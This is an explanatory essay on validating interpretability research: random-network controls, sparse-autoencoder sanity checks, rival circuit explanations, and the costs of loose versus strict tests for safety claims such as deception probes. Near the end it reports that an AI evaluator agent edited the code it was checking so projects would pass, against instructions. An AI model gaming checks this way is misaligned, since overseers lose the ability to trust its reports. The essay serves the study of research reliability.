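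A random layer scrambles its input without destroying it, so a probe can still detect which words a sentence contains. This could also affect probes for deception. Suppose a probe separates a model's honest statements from its lies with 95% accuracy. If a probe on a randomised copy of the model reaches 93% on the same text, both probes are mostly detecting how the lies are worded.

This control doesn't require a small model or a compact mechanism. According to Méloux and colleagues, several versions need at most one extra run of the model, so requiring the control would do little to push researchers towards toy tasks.

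### Readable features from random weights

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can pass their usual tests even when trained on random networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a language model describe each one. The language model was then given text with some words marked, and judged from the description whether the feature was active on those words.

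In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. A control that replaced every word with fresh random noise scored close to chance, so the test could detect a complete absence of structure, but not whether the model had learned anything.

Features from randomised models may score well because many respond to only one or a few words, which makes them easy to describe. One was described as the concept of nouns for tasks, responsibilities and jobs, often in a professional setting, but in all three of the examples given it was responding to the word "tasks". The team also measured how many different words activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the random models they mostly still responded to one or a few.

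Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is poor evidence that SAEs find something real in trained models, though they don't conclude that SAEs find nothing real. They also found that the gap between trained and random models was wider in small models than in large ones. An earlier study of one-layer models had found that the scores separated the two well. Researchers who validated this test on a toy model would therefore have trusted it too much on a large one.

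*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data that packed 3,200 known features into lists of 100 numbers. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. Four SAE designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. An SAE could easily miss the feature for a rare behaviour such as deception.

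They then trained SAEs on real language models while holding some parts at or near random values, and compared them with ordinary SAEs.

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Readability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding features that match known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

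The comparison is a little less damning than it looks. One of the partly random versions let each feature's direction move as long as its similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. That still allows a similarity of up to 0.6 to some meaningful direction, whereas two random directions in a model of that size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So this version could have learned a good deal. The experiment with known features doesn't have this problem and supports the Google DeepMind team's doubts about reconstruction scores.

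### When thousands of explanations pass

Researchers can also reach false findings about a network that has learned something, because several incompatible explanations may pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the team could check every possible circuit.

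One study found 85 circuits in a network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. Matching each circuit's neurons to logic gates such as AND and OR produced an average of 535.8 explanations that fitted, or 45,543 in total. The study also worked in the other direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that behaved like each step. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether, even though the test involved changing a step and checking that the network's output changed to match.

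*The Dead Salmons* has a simpler example of how this happens. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Either neuron does the task perfectly when a researcher sets the other to 0. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between them, because the two single-neuron circuits are the same size. But if the researcher forces A to 1 when the input is 0, the real network outputs 1, while a circuit containing only B outputs 0. Only the circuit with both neurons matches the network in every case.

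In this example, a stricter test finds the answer that a looser one misses. The completeness test that Wang and colleagues used in 2022 has a similar purpose. In a large model, though, nobody knows in advance which changes will distinguish the rival explanations.

The XOR networks are very different from language models, where the number of explanations may not grow the same way. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000, but training a network on several tasks at once reduced it. The team also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

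Méloux and colleagues ask whether someone who only wants to predict or control a model needs a unique explanation. Uniqueness matters when the competing explanations lead to different predictions about new situations. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model that chooses a masculine word for "doctor". One neuron seems responsible, but in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the neuron could be detecting either. The model is biased if the neuron detects doctors, but the neuron isn't evidence of bias if it detects men. Only examples from outside the training data can show which one it detects.

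### Strict scores that pick the wrong circuit

So far the errors have come from tests that are too weak, but a demanding score can also favour the wrong explanation. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, an October 2026 study of circuit-discovery methods, examined whether faithfulness picks the better of two circuits of equal size. The faithfulness test replaces the signals from everything outside the circuit, so the parts inside receive inputs they would never normally get. A circuit can score well because it works on those inputs, even if it is a worse explanation of how the model normally works.

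The team counted a circuit as better if it matched the full model's answers more often on new prompts or, for one task, if it gave more correct answers. They compared circuits found by four automated methods on four well-studied tasks. Faithfulness scores ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2–24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. The loss in performance was usually small, at about one or two percentage points.

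Faithfulness scores were sometimes much less reliable when the researchers used zeros as the replacement signals. They tested this on models built to contain a known mechanism, comparing the true circuit with versions in which they had deliberately swapped some of the connections. In the worst of ten tasks, the altered circuit scored higher on faithfulness than the true one in 72% of comparisons. On average, the altered circuits that scored higher agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often than the true circuit did. With signals taken from other prompts, the error rate on the same task was 1.1%.

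The team restored some of the model's normal signals in 100 wrong rankings to test whether the unnatural inputs were to blame. This reversed 96 of the rankings. They tried up to 50 combinations for each ranking, which made success more likely, but they counted a reversal only if it also held on new prompts.

Their measure of the better circuit isn't perfect either, because it also replaces signals outside the circuit. But the known mechanisms scored at least 97% on it, so it seems a reasonable guide.

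Raising the required faithfulness score wouldn't fix this, and it might favour circuits that happen to suit the artificial conditions. Requiring several scores to agree would help only partly. Among the automatically discovered circuits for the four well-studied tasks, the worse circuit did better on three different scores in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons.

### What turned up when someone ran the code

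A claim can also fail for more ordinary reasons, such as missing code or a conclusion that contradicts the results. Reviewers who read only the paper will miss many of these problems. *The Story is Not the Science*, from February 2026, describes an AI agent that reruns interpretability experiments and checks them against a list of questions. The team tested it on 30 projects, 20 produced by AI agents and ten consisting of code that people had released with their papers.

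Over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had a failure of coherence, such as a conclusion that didn't follow from the evidence. In one AI-generated project on indirect object identification, the report said the evidence "strongly supports" the proposed circuit, but the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning it slightly preferred the wrong name. In another, removing the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random parts of the model. One human project had no code for two of the experiments in its paper.

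These percentages suggest that a polished write-up is weak evidence. They don't mean that 90% of interpretability findings are false, because two-thirds of the projects came from AI agents, a project failed if any one of three checks found a problem, and the problems included missing software packages.

The AI agent caught 67 of the 87 problems that human experts found in the same projects, and it found 51 more. When the team stopped it from running the code, its agreement with the experts fell from over 80% to about 45%.

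### Counting the errors

Looser standards let through more errors, but they also let through true discoveries that stricter standards would reject. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 200 are true. A strict test detects 50% of the true ones and wrongly accepts 5% of the false ones. A loose test detects 90% of the true ones but wrongly accepts 30% of the false ones.

| Test | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are true |
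|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 40 | 71% |
| Loose | 180 | 240 | 43% |
| Hard to pass, but poor at catching errors | 100 | 240 | 29% |
| Loose, then strict | 90 | 12 | 88% |

The loose test finds 80 more truths at the price of 200 more errors. Let V be the value of a true discovery, which is lost if the test misses it, and C the cost of relying on a false claim. The totals are:

strict = 100V − 40C

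loose = 180V − 240C

The loose test is better when V is more than 2.5 times C. That is plausible early in a project, when a false lead wastes a few days and a real one could start a new line of research.

Safety decisions are different because false claims can do more harm. Suppose a company releases a model because a detector found no sign of deception, and a false claim of this kind does ten times as much harm as a true one does good. The strict test then has a total value of −300V and the loose one −2,220V. The company would do better to rely on neither until it had a more accurate test.

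The best choice also depends on how many of the hypotheses are true. If only 50 of the 1,000 were true, 34% of the claims that passed the strict test would hold, compared with 14% of those that passed the loose one. Research on deception probably starts with a larger share of wrong guesses, because people have less idea where to look. Loose standards may therefore produce the most errors on the topics where strict standards are hardest to meet.

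In the third row, researchers make 80 fewer true discoveries than with the loose test and get no added protection against false ones. A rule that demands high faithfulness scores could have the same result if the search for circuits can find one that passes whether or not it is real. A control with random networks, however, targets false discoveries and may reject few true ones. Both rules can be called strict, so a general argument for or against strictness is hard to settle.

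### One standard for exploring, another for deciding

The last row of the table shows a compromise in which researchers use the loose test to choose 420 hypotheses, then apply the strict test only to those. They end up with 90 true claims and 12 false ones, and run the strict test less than half as often. The other 90 true hypotheses that passed the loose test stay on record as leads.

This works so well only because the example assumes the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If every false claim that passes the strict test also passes the loose one, 40 false claims get through and the first stage adds no protection.

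People on both sides of the argument could accept this division. Méloux and colleagues say their framework isn't meant for exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses. Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive so that people can use them to evaluate models. Olah and Jermyn's "signal of structure" could justify following up an observation, while a company that planned to act on that observation could ask for a confirmatory test agreed in advance, as psychologists do with registered reports.

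However, researchers sometimes come to treat exploratory claims as settled, as Cammarata's account of superposition illustrates. Labelling a result "preliminary" won't prevent this if later researchers ignore the label. It would help to apply the stricter standard to decisions instead of papers, so that whoever approves a model's release has to show that each claim they rely on meets it.

The standard could also depend on whether a claim is alarming or reassuring. Weak evidence that a model is hiding something may be enough to justify a closer look, since a false alarm takes up some investigators' time. Evidence that a model is hiding nothing should meet a much higher bar, because a mistake could put a dangerous model into use. Researchers could then publish rough, early work on deception without anyone treating it as a safety guarantee.

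### Whether AI can make strictness cheap

If AI agents could run the strict tests, researchers might not have to choose between careful work and difficult subjects. There are already signs of this in the February study. Human experts took 2.2 hours on average to check a project, and over three hours for many human-written ones. The AI agent usually took less than 30 minutes for an AI-generated project and about an hour for a human-written one.

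Interpretability is also better suited to this kind of checking than most fields. In *ReplicatorBench*, Rajtmajer and Wu (2026) found that AI agents could design and run replications in social science but struggled to find the new data they needed. An agent checking a claim about an open model can generate new data by running the model.

Independent reproduction is harder than rerunning finished code. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four AI agents to reproduce a central result from each of 100 recent machine learning papers. The best agent reproduced 41% of the results where the original researchers had released their code, data and trained model. The best rate was 27% where the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% where it had to write the code. The test didn't include the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the best rates today are probably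 higher.

At rates like these, a successful reproduction is stronger evidence than a failed one. Suppose that half of all claims are sound, and that an agent reproduces 41% of the sound ones and 5% of the unsound ones. A success raises the chance that a claim is sound from 50% to 89%, but a failure lowers it only to 38%. A reviewer who rejected every paper an agent couldn't reproduce would throw out more than half of the sound ones, and would probably reject unusual work most often.

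Missing records limit even a very capable agent. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found that 83% of the systems came with released code, but only 38% came with the random seeds and logs needed to repeat a run exactly.

Agents can also get the right answer without checking it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent explain the parts of circuits from six published analyses. Its explanations compared well with the human ones, but the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to have memorised at least one of the analyses and could guess others from superficial clues. Some of the published answers were also doubtful. Researchers had labelled one attention head as attending to the previous token, but on ordinary text that token got the most attention only 42% of the time, so an agent that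 correctly rejected the label would have lost marks.

Evaluators also need to be checked. In early runs of the February study, the AI agent sometimes edited the code it was evaluating so that a project would pass, despite instructions not to. Stricter prompts mostly stopped this, and the team also restricted which files the agent could change.

Checks that take little labor will probably help most with controls that researchers already know how to specify, such as rerunning an analysis on 100 random networks or a thousand new prompts. An agent can run these controls overnight for studies of deception as well as arithmetic, but for deception someone still has to decide which of the model's statements count as lies.
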